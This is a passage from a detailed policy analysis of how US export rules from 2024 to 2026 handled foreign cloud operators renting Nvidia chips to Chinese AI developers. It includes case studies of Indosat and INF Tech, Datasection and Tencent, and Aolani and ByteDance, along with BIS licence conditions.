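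A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to tell the provider about a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would have had to report the deal to BIS within 30 days of it, or within 15 days if the provider dealt with the customer directly. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate owner, estimated the number of operations in the training run, and given the run's expected dates and the type of chip. BIS planned to set the technical threshold for such models later.

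In one of BIS's examples, on co-location, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client on computers in another firm's building, and the American company has to file the report. In the invented chain of 1,000 H100s, the neocloud, not the Malaysian host, would have had to file, but only if the neocloud was American.

None of this would have stopped a Chinese customer from renting chips. BIS could have restricted the accounts of particular foreigners, or of people in particular countries, after finding that they were involved in malicious cyber activity. A Shanghai developer training an ordinary commercial model would have appeared in a report but could have kept renting chips.

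Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service IaaS providers* shows no step after the consultation. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports and the resellers' duties. The 2021 order would still have allowed BIS to finalise the requirement for basic customer checks, but neither tracker records that it did.

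### Approving the operator in advance

In October 2024 BIS offered data-centre operators "validated end user" status in return for information about their tenants. BIS clears companies with this status in advance, so suppliers can ship to them without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended it to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, apart from those in D:5.

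That condition excluded most of the Southeast Asian rental trade. An operator in the United Arab Emirates could save its suppliers a great deal of paperwork by applying, but one in Malaysia could already buy H100s without a licence, so it had no reason to show BIS its customer list. BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications.

An applicant had to list its current and potential customers unless exceptional circumstances, such as a legal prohibition, prevented it from doing so. It also had to disclose its dealings with organisations on the Entity List and other American blacklists, describe its security, and explain how much computing power each kind of use required. A cloud provider had to explain how it controlled its tenants' access. The applicant's government had to give the United States assurances about safe use of the technology. Officials from the Departments of Commerce,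 State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application.

If they approved it, BIS sent a letter setting out the conditions. These could require the operator to bar people working for organisations or countries of concern, admit American inspectors, or keep the computing power it supplied to such customers below a set threshold. The operator then had to report to BIS every six months on the chips it held, how it was using them, its current customers, and what those customers used.

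To keep these promises, an operator would have needed to find out each tenant's legal name, where its ultimate parent was headquartered, whether it was working for a listed organisation, how many chips it was using and for what purpose. The seller in the invented chain had to find out almost none of this. An inspector could also have compared the customer list with the access records, which would have checked remote use much better than counting servers.

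Resellers remained a difficulty because the rule required a list of "customers", and a reseller is a customer. An operator might have listed the Japanese reseller and described its use as resale, unless the approval letter demanded more. But if the operator had promised to limit the computing power that reached Chinese companies, it would have had to find out who was using the reseller's capacity to know whether it was keeping that promise. BIS set the conditions case by case and published no figure for the threshold, so the public rule does not show how strictly BIS would have treated resale.

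### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of its requirements. As Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer and the destination. The rule gave operators in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia a reason to seek approval.

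BIS sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, and Tier 2 was everywhere else. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic quota for each Tier 2 country at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which a country could double by making commitments to the American government.

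BIS also divided the data-centre approval programme into two statuses, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes. Chips could reach a data centre in a Tier 2 country through the following main routes.

| Route | Who could use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal validated end user | Approved operators with headquarters in Tier 1 | At least 75% of the operator's AI computing power in Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country |
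| National validated end user | Approved operators with headquarters in Tier 2 | About 320,000 advanced chips over two years |
| Small-order exemption | Individual customers outside Tier 3 and without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP a year |
| Ordinary licence | Other buyers | The country's quota |

Universal status offered a large cloud company one authorisation for many countries. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), an official notice to exporters, describes it as meant for data centres that own their computing capacity. Under the percentage limits, an operator with a million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 750,000 of them in Tier 1 countries, including 500,000 in the United States if it was an American company. It could have put up to 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country, such as Malaysia, so it would have needed sites in at least four Tier 2 countries to place the remaining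 250,000 there.

The percentages limited where the chips could be located but not who could use them. A Chinese company might have rented all 70,000 chips in Malaysia or none of them, depending on what the operator had promised BIS about its tenants. The limits hardly affected renting in Tier 1. A Japanese cloud company could have bought as many chips as it liked for a data centre in Japan, where Tencent later rented capacity.

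The small-order exemption would also have let buyers rent out some capacity without making any promises about their tenants. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the White House described 26.9 million TPP as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The 1,000 H100s in the invented chain fall well below that, so the Singaporean investment company could have bought them without a licence or an approval. The full allowance of 1,700 H100s could finish the illustrative training run of 10^25 operations in a little under six months. BIS evidently accepted this to spare universities and small companies the paperwork.

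### Controlling the trained model

The Diffusion Rule could also have restricted rentals through a new control on model weights. Weights are the values of a model's parameters after training, and a tenant who rents chips to train a model wants to take them away. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish them. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times as many as in the illustrative run.

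A Chinese client could have rented the chips, but sending the finished weights to Shanghai would have required a licence that BIS intended to refuse. The control also covered weights produced abroad on American-designed chips, so training in Malaysia instead of Virginia would not have avoided it. Because a file of model weights counts as technology under the EAR, BIS did not have to decide whether computing power was a service. The cloud company would have needed much the same information as under the January 2024 proposal, including the size of the training run and the location of the client's parent company.

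The control would have affected few tenants at first. Ten thousand H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, and a developer could train a useful model with far fewer. The control also exempted models with published weights, and several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. It would have mattered most to a large company training a model with unpublished weights on a very large rented cluster, which was arguably what worried BIS most.

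### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also promised a replacement. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS repealed it in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

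BIS said it withdrew the rule mainly because the rule would burden American companies and hold back innovation, and because dozens of countries would resent being placed in a second tier. Tan links the decision to a broader policy of promoting AI exports, in the hope that foreign buyers would come to depend on American technology. Customer checks could work against that policy by raising costs for foreign data centres and making Chinese chips more attractive to them.

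The diplomatic objection was serious because the quotas treated friendly governments as possible sources of leaks. The argument about Chinese chips was weaker in the short term because Chinese suppliers, as Tan notes, were severely short of AI chips to export. A Malaysian operator put off by American paperwork would have struggled to find enough Chinese hardware to replace its Nvidia orders.

Some other arguments for leaving rentals alone had little to do with the tiers. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so they may learn something about a Chinese developer's work if it rents from one. That is a reason to tolerate rentals from Amazon or Oracle, but a much weaker reason to tolerate rentals from a Malaysian neocloud. Tan also reports the view that Washington could cut off cloud access only once, and should save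 the threat until China's AI development became more dangerous.

Supporters of cloud controls answer that it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip to a company but let that company use it over a network. They think access to American chips gives Chinese developers time to catch up with their American competitors, whom they may then undercut, and doesn't make those developers loyal customers.

National Law Review criticised BIS for withdrawing the rule before it had a replacement. The criticism is fair with regard to tenants, because BIS could have dropped the country quotas and tiers it objected to and still required operators to report their customers. Instead, it left the question of tenants to older rules and new guidance.

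### What a seller still had to ask

BIS published the guidance on the day of the announcement. In a statement on AI training, it warned that a supplier might need a licence to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew both that the provider would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS said that a new use for chips already in a data centre could require a licence on the same grounds, as could help from an American citizen or company.

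In a second document, which dealt mainly with the diversion of chips, BIS listed warning signs for sellers. One was a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the servers it had ordered, since such a buyer may be planning to send them somewhere else. BIS also advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review.

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would run around 8,000 H100s, or fewer if it also has to power the cooling. The 1,000 chips in the invented chain need about 1.3 megawatts. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would need roughly 4 megawatts, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s more than 25. A 10-megawatt test would therefore have caught the Tencent cluster but missed the other two, unless they shared a building with enough other servers. A seller can use a building's capacity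 to judge whether a large tenant could fit there, but not to identify the tenants.

If the Singaporean investment company had ordered its 1,000 H100s in June 2025, the seller would still have had to make the same checks on the buyer and the destination as in 2024. If the seller knew of a planned tenant, it would have had to consider whether the chips were "for" that tenant under the 2023 rule, and whether the tenant would use them for weapons or military intelligence.

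If the buyer truthfully replied that it had no tenant yet, and nothing else looked wrong, the seller could still ship the chips without getting a customer list or asking again later. If the buyer named the Shanghai developer and described an ordinary commercial chatbot, the May statement on training did not clearly require a licence. Whether the seller needed one again depended on the words "for an entity", which most companies read narrowly. BIS had also dropped the restrictions on model weights, according to National Law Review.

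BIS continued to ask stricter questions where a buyer needed a licence and it could negotiate the terms. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration later applied many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks in agreements with particular countries and in individual cases. For example, when it announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements". An operator in the Gulf might therefore have to report to BIS on its tenants, while an operator in Malaysia could buy the same chips without having to do so.

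## Mid-2025 to early 2026: clusters bought by one company and reserved for a Chinese tenant

The Chinese institutions in the 2024 tenders mostly wanted a cloud account or a few servers that somebody already owned. By 2025, large Chinese customers were agreeing to rent entire clusters before a company outside China bought the chips. That company often used the rental contract to raise the money for the purchase.

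The change matters legally because a seller's duties depend on what it knows when it ships. An owner with a signed contract can name its tenant if the seller asks, unlike the owner in the hypothetical chain of 1,000 H100s. In one of the cases below, the seller had found the tenant itself.

Chinese developers were also still taking work to existing data centres. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. The engineers may have carried the drives for speed rather than secrecy, since a petabyte of training data takes more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

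### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks at its own site. The tenant was INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up founded by Qi Yuan, an American citizen who heads an AI institute at Fudan University.

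Aivres, which shipped the racks, made its deal with Indosat in mid-2024, but Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025. There was no separate reseller between Indosat, the owner, and INF Tech, the tenant.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese technology company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, but Aivres is an American company and could still buy from Nvidia. According to Tan, the United States extended its controls in 2025 to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, then suspended the extension under a one-year truce with China. Inspur's one-third stake would have been too small for the extension to apply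 to Aivres.

PC Gamer also reports that the racks ended up in China. The other accounts of the same investigation place them in Jakarta. The difference matters because moving them to China would have been smuggling, which is what Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of in a separate case.

The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources for its reporting that Aivres helped find the tenant and that Fudan representatives were present at the negotiations. INF Tech and Indosat did not dispute the arrangement in their quoted replies. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications and complied with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers went through the same regulation, "whether it is a US company or a China company". Nvidia said its compliance team clears partners before they receive products, a check that covers companies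 like Indosat but not their tenants. Aivres did not respond. These accounts do not include INF Tech's rent or the length of its contract.

Lawyers told the *Journal* that the deal broke no rules. Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole* adds their condition that INF Tech must not use the chips directly to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the BIS statement of May 2025. Tom's Hardware gives a weaker reason, that Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan are not on the Entity List. The 2023 rule covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, whether or not it is on any list, and INF Tech is headquartered in Shanghai. Aivres had introduced the tenant, so it could hardly have claimed not to know who would use the chips. The sale was therefore lawful only if the chips were "for" Indosat, which is how most companies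 would have read the rule at the time.

Tom's Hardware also says the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the *Journal* only that the rule would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customer. Kendler's version is better. The Jakarta racks have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, three times the rule's small-order exemption and about seven times the threshold BIS chose in November 2026. Indosat would probably have needed a licence or an approval. BIS could then have asked who the tenant was, but it might still have approved the deal.

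### Datasection, NowNaw and Tencent

Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company, sold data analytics and marketing services before it moved into AI data centres. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was the main customer for Datasection's chips. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) describes that report in detail, and Datasection's announcements to investors confirm the main figures but not the tenant's name.

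Datasection announced the Osaka purchase and its rental contract within a week of each other in July 2025, in *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) and *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). It published the final terms for Sydney that December, in a second *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) and *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). The name of the Sydney host comes from w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

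| | Osaka | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Giga Computing, Taiwan | Inventec, Taiwan |
| Owner | Datasection | Datasection |
| Host | Datasection's planned site in Osaka Prefecture | DigiCo Infrastructure REIT |
| Intermediary | NowNaw Japan, Tokyo | NowNaw Japan, Tokyo |
| Tenant | Reportedly Tencent | Reportedly Tencent |
| Chips | 5,000 B200s | 10,000 B300s |
| Price of the servers | $272 million | $521 million |
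| Rent | $135 million a year | $297 million a year, plus $74 million for set-up |
| Contract length | Three years; Datasection may extend by two | Three years; Datasection may extend by two |
| Rent over three years | $406 million | $891 million |

The *Financial Times* put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, the sum of the Osaka contract and the original $800 million Sydney contract. The December changes raised the total to about $1.37 billion. Tan's figure of 15,000 B200s evidently combines the two orders. The Sydney order was for B200s until the customer asked for the newer B300s.

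Datasection describes the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". People who spoke to the *Financial Times* identified it as Tencent. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that *Barron's* was told the same by a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, cited confidentiality and would not confirm it. Tencent said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal", which defends renting in general but does not deny this deal. The identification is probably right, though the two newspapers may have shared a source.

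Datasection said that its projects complied with all applicable laws. Ishihara later said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips, a claim that ServerNews also reports. This is puzzling because, on the usual reading of the rules, a Japanese company needed no licence to receive the chips in Japan or Australia. If BIS did issue one, it had a chance to ask about the tenant and attach conditions. But neither account identifies a licence, and Ishihara may have meant an informal answer from an official, together with Nvidia's ordinary customer vetting.

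The tenant's contract goes through NowNaw, an arrangement that MEXC says is meant to protect client data. NowNaw was founded in October 2022. It had share capital of 10 million yen, about $69,000, and one person owned 90 per cent of the company. Yet by w.media's figures it accounted for 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026. Datasection also pays NowNaw to develop TAIZA, the software that manages the clusters, and to do some of the operation and maintenance.

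### The capacity that Tencent rented first

The *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was already using chips near Osaka, but Datasection's notices suggest a slower start. Some of the B200 servers arrived in August 2025, but the customer then asked for a larger allocation, and Datasection postponed the opening from September to December (*大口受注に関するお知らせ*, 2025). In July 2026 it was still preparing its first Japanese site and taking delivery of B300s there, according to Datasection (2026). By then the site was in Inzai, near Tokyo. w.media reports a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok, which matches the Osaka order in size and model, but does not say that they are the same chips.

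Datasection began serving the customer in September 2025, without waiting for its own chips, by using chips owned by a foreign company it will not name. The October bill was $25.8 million, enough to rent about 11,000 B200s at the Osaka price. For at least the first several months, the customer was therefore mainly using another company's chips, which a check on Datasection's purchases would have missed.

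According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), the foreign owner sold the capacity to Datasection through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up. Datasection then supplied it to the customer through NowNaw. Routing the capacity through Datasection had no obvious technical purpose, since NowNaw or a company it had set up was the intermediary in both steps, but it gave Datasection the revenue.

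Datasection left the arrangement in August 2026, effective 1 April, and accepted $35 million from NowNaw as a fee for arranging the deal. The companies based the fee on Datasection's estimated gross profit for the remaining 18 months. The customer had been paying about $33.2 million a month, or roughly $600 million over 18 months, so Datasection's margin as a reseller was around 6 per cent, or somewhat more if it accepted less than the full estimate. Datasection kept its contracts for the Japanese and Australian sites, where it would own the chips, but reported further delays at both.

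### How the tenant pays for the chips

The Osaka contract works out at $3.09 per chip-hour. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* also derives this figure from the filing. Datasection was paying about $54,400 per chip, including the server, so two years of rent at that rate would equal the purchase price.

Datasection did not have $272 million to spare, so it planned to use $34 million in advance payments from customers and borrow the other $238 million. The advance equals three months' rent under the contract. A lender would see $406 million of promised income against a $238 million loan. Without a tenant, the lender would be relying on the resale value of the chips and Datasection's short record in the business.

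The contract is less profitable for Datasection than the gap between $272 million and $406 million suggests. This assumes that Datasection repays the loan in three equal annual instalments at 8 per cent interest, and that space and power cost $200 per kilowatt a month. Neither rate is unusual. The 625 servers draw nearly 9 megawatts.

| Over three years | $ million |
|---|---|
| Rent received | 406 |
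| Servers | −272 |
| Interest | −39 |
| Space and power | −63 |
| Left for staff, network, NowNaw's share, tax and profit | 32 |

Most of the profit would come in years four and five, after Datasection has repaid the loan. Extending the contract at the same rent would bring in another $271 million, against about $42 million for space and power. MEXC reports that Datasection spreads the cost of its chips over five years, so the company already assumes in its accounts that the chips will earn money after the first contract ends.

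Datasection holds the option to extend, so if newer chips have pushed rents down by 2028, it can make the customer keep paying $3.09. If rents have risen, it can let the contract end and find someone who will pay more. On paper, Tencent has taken on most of the risk that the chips will lose value. In practice, the option may be worth less, because Datasection's claim is on NowNaw, which could not pay such sums unless the customer paid first.

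In Sydney, Datasection expected the tenant to pay $150 million in advance, or 29 per cent of the price of the servers, compared with 12 per cent in Osaka. It planned to raise $308 million through loans and the remaining $64 million by issuing share warrants. The tenant had also chosen the chip model and agreed to pay for a cluster "dedicated exclusively" to it. Datasection contributed its suppliers in Taiwan, its ability to borrow and its Japanese headquarters, which Tencent could not have supplied itself.

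These facts affect how the words "for an entity" apply. A cloud company that buys chips for the general market and later rents some to Tencent has a good argument that it bought them for itself. That argument is weaker when the tenant asked for the purchase, specified the model, paid part of the price in advance and reserved the whole cluster. Datasection could still make it, because it owned the servers, owed the debt and could keep the servers after the tenant left.

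### The right to cancel

According to MEXC, a clause in the Datasection contracts lets the company cancel if the rules between the United States and China tighten again. Without it, a new American rule could have forced Datasection to break either export law or a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If Datasection cancels under the clause, it owes no damages for the remaining years, and Tencent has to find computing power elsewhere.

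The clause doesn't cancel the debt. Datasection would lose about $2.6 million in rent for each idle week in Osaka, while interest and hosting bills continued. Ishihara was relaxed about this. He said demand was so high that in the worst case "we may have to stop the operation for, let's say, one week" before another customer took over.

Later prices give him some support. Tom's Hardware reports that rents were still climbing in August 2026, and Tencent's president said then that the company could sell its existing orders at a profit of more than 30 per cent. But a rule strict enough to make Datasection cancel would probably force out other Chinese tenants in the same month, putting their clusters on the market together. A new customer might take the Osaka chips quickly but insist on paying less. If that customer paid a fifth less, Datasection would lose $27 million a year, which would more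 than wipe out the $32 million that remains after three years in the illustration above.

The clause lets Datasection leave the contract if the law changes. It does not control how the tenant uses the chips, which would require access to records and a right to suspend service for suspicious work. The clause also suggests that Datasection knew who its customer was, or at least where it came from, since a company renting to an American or European tenant would have little reason to worry about rules aimed at China.

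### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent's two largest Chinese rivals, Alibaba and ByteDance, had similar arrangements, training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips owned by non-Chinese operators. The report, as summarised by TechSpot, relied on people with direct knowledge of the work, who said the shift began in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

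According to TechSpot, parts of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao took place abroad. Tan thinks both companies relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Neither account gives the number of chips or the share of each run done abroad, so it is safer to call offshore clusters important to these models than to say they produced them. The companies increasingly ran trained models in China on Chinese chips, which are better suited to that work than to training.

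DeepSeek was an exception. It had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China. Engineers from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, were also working at DeepSeek's headquarters to adapt its software to Huawei's hardware.

Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely preferred Southeast Asia to American data centres because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders.

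The most detailed case is ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026. Aolani had been renting H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani planned to spend about $2.5 billion on 500 racks with 36,000 B200 chips for ByteDance's use. The supplier was again Aivres. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes this as a plan that might still fall through, though initial payments had reportedly been made. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

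Tan's argument that 2,300 chips are far too few to train a frontier model has some merit for INF Tech, but it is weaker for a cluster of 36,000 B200s. Such a cluster is equivalent to about 82,000 H100s and, at the efficiency assumed earlier, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights at that amount of training compute.

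Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the plan would have multiplied its holdings about 25 times. Tom's Hardware could not establish who was funding the plan. Nvidia said it had no objection and that it vets all its cloud partners before they receive chips.

A smaller ByteDance deal shows that a lender may want a tenant monitored. Nscale, a British neocloud, rented 2,304 B200s in Norway to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Spring supplied $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. Nscale had financed chip purchases with $35 million of equity and a $105 million loan from Macquarie, an Australian bank. Macquarie required Nscale to monitor Spring's use of the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations"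 that might breach American export controls. Nscale also had a third party investigate both Spring and ByteDance.

Macquarie had a commercial reason to be strict, because if the US government found a violation and the tenant had to leave, Nscale would lose most of its income and might be unable to repay the loan. The public learned of the arrangement only because Nscale attached the loan agreement to its application to list its shares in the United States.

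### What a check of the buyer would have found

BIS judges a buyer by where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, a test it restated in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *米国商務省産業安全保障局、先端コンピューティング輸出規制の継続を明確化* (2026).

Indosat is an established telecoms company with a data centre in Jakarta. According to Zero Hedge, its joint owners are Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a supplier had to decide whether either owner was Indosat's ultimate parent. If it was Ooredoo, the sale needed no licence, just as it would have needed none if Indosat had bought the racks for Indonesian banks. Checking the shareholder register would not have revealed INF Tech's involvement.

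Datasection is headquartered and listed in Tokyo. First Plus, a Singapore investment company, was due to put up to 50 billion yen into it through warrants. MEXC reports that a Chinese national owns First Plus, which wanted to keep its stake below a third and had given up its voting rights. This did not make Datasection Chinese under the export rules, which depend on where a parent company has its headquarters, not on its owner's nationality. Datasection's customer was NowNaw, another Tokyo company, so an investigator would have had to ask who NowNaw's customer was to find Tencent.

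Aolani had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, operations in Malaysia and a place in Nvidia's partner programme, so it too would probably have passed. Its finances were more informative than its ownership. A company with $100 million of hardware cannot buy another $2.5 billion worth without outside backing, and asking where the money was coming from would soon have led a seller to ByteDance. Asking Datasection the same question would have revealed its customer's advance payments, which Datasection had disclosed to its shareholders.

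## November 2025 to May 2026: licences and a bill that look beyond the buyer

Under the usual reading of the rules, Aivres needed no licence to sell Aolani 36,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia, so no official had a reason to ask who would rent them. Sales to the Gulf states and to China did need licences, so BIS could ask. Between November 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved large sales to both, on conditions that still applied after delivery. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly.

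### Licences for the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the US government authorised chip sales to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi start-up. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Nvidia's GB300 is a module with two B300 chips, but the department wrote of "Blackwell chips", so it probably counted individual chips. If so, each company could build a cluster about as large as the one Aolani planned for ByteDance. Each company's allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole UAE. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the allowance as an amount of computing power, so a company could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips instead.

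The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements that it did not publish. BIS already had a model in the customer reports and limits of its 2024 programme for approved data centres, but the department has not disclosed whether the Gulf licences contain similar terms, or whether G42 and Humain may resell capacity and, if so, to whom.

In November 2025 Microsoft described its UAE licences, giving more detail about quantities than about conditions. Under President Biden it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft compared the chips by TPP, the new licences cover only about 5,600 GB300s. Microsoft is an American company, and checking its ownership does not show who rents its chips. Any limit on who rents them has to come from the licences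 or from Microsoft's own policies.

This secrecy is normal under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, which keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. As a result, if a reporter found a Chinese developer renting chips from G42, nobody outside the company and the government could tell whether the rental breached the licence or BIS had expressly allowed it.

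The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the approvals a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership", as The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports. Gabe Amo, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, accused President Trump of selling chips to the Gulf without strong guardrails, in a debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge who is right without the text of the licences. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent. BIS can certainly reuse the terms, but other operators will have trouble following the precedent because they can't read those terms.

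### What BIS asks before an H200 goes to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did publish its questions when it reopened sales of some advanced chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of these chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies, but its Blackwell data-centre chips do not. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

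Oddly, the policy was stricter on exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad than to those in China. For example, BIS would consider an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Shanghai on its merits, but it kept the presumption of denial for sending the same chips to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. That subsidiary could still rent Blackwells, which are much more powerful.

Some of the conditions protect American customers. For example, an exporter may not delay their orders, and for any given chip model, it may not send China more than half the computing power it has shipped within the United States. The conditions on use and users depend on the following information.

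| What BIS wants to know | Where the answer comes from | Independent check before shipment |
|---|---|---|
| How powerful the chips are | Exporter | An American laboratory tests a sample |
| Whether barred groups will have access, including remotely | Exporter, relying largely on the buyer | None required |
| How the buyer screens its customers | Buyer, through the exporter | None required |
| Which remote users from eight named countries the buyer intends to serve | Buyer, or another party that knows them | None required |
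| Where trained models will go | Buyer or its tenants, through the exporter | None required |
| How the buyer protects the site | Exporter | None required |

The applicant has to certify all this to BIS but will usually depend on the Chinese buyer for information about tenants. The list of remote users must include any who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Being listed does not disqualify a tenant. Most customers of a cloud company in Shanghai will be Chinese, and BIS bars only narrower groups, such as military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List.

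The January 2026 rule requires an exporter to confirm that no listed organisation will have remote access to the H200s it is selling. This is much stricter than the 2009 advice, under which a listed company such as iFlytek could rent A100s.

BIS asks only for "intended" remote users, meaning those the buyer expects when the exporter applies. The rule contains no general duty to update the list, though BIS could add one to a licence. If the buyer or a tenant offers cloud services, the exporter must also verify that they will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Taken literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing its weights. BIS may not have intended that, since the EAR generally do not cover published technology, but it included no exemption.

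Barred groups are also not allowed to use a model trained on the chips, even indirectly. A cloud company can refuse an account to a military institute, but it cannot easily find out whether an officer is using a tenant's public chatbot.

The only independent test is of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in the sale and do the work on American soil. No comparable body has to examine the customer screening. BIS reserved the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but its officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. Tan also cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to check even hardware exports.

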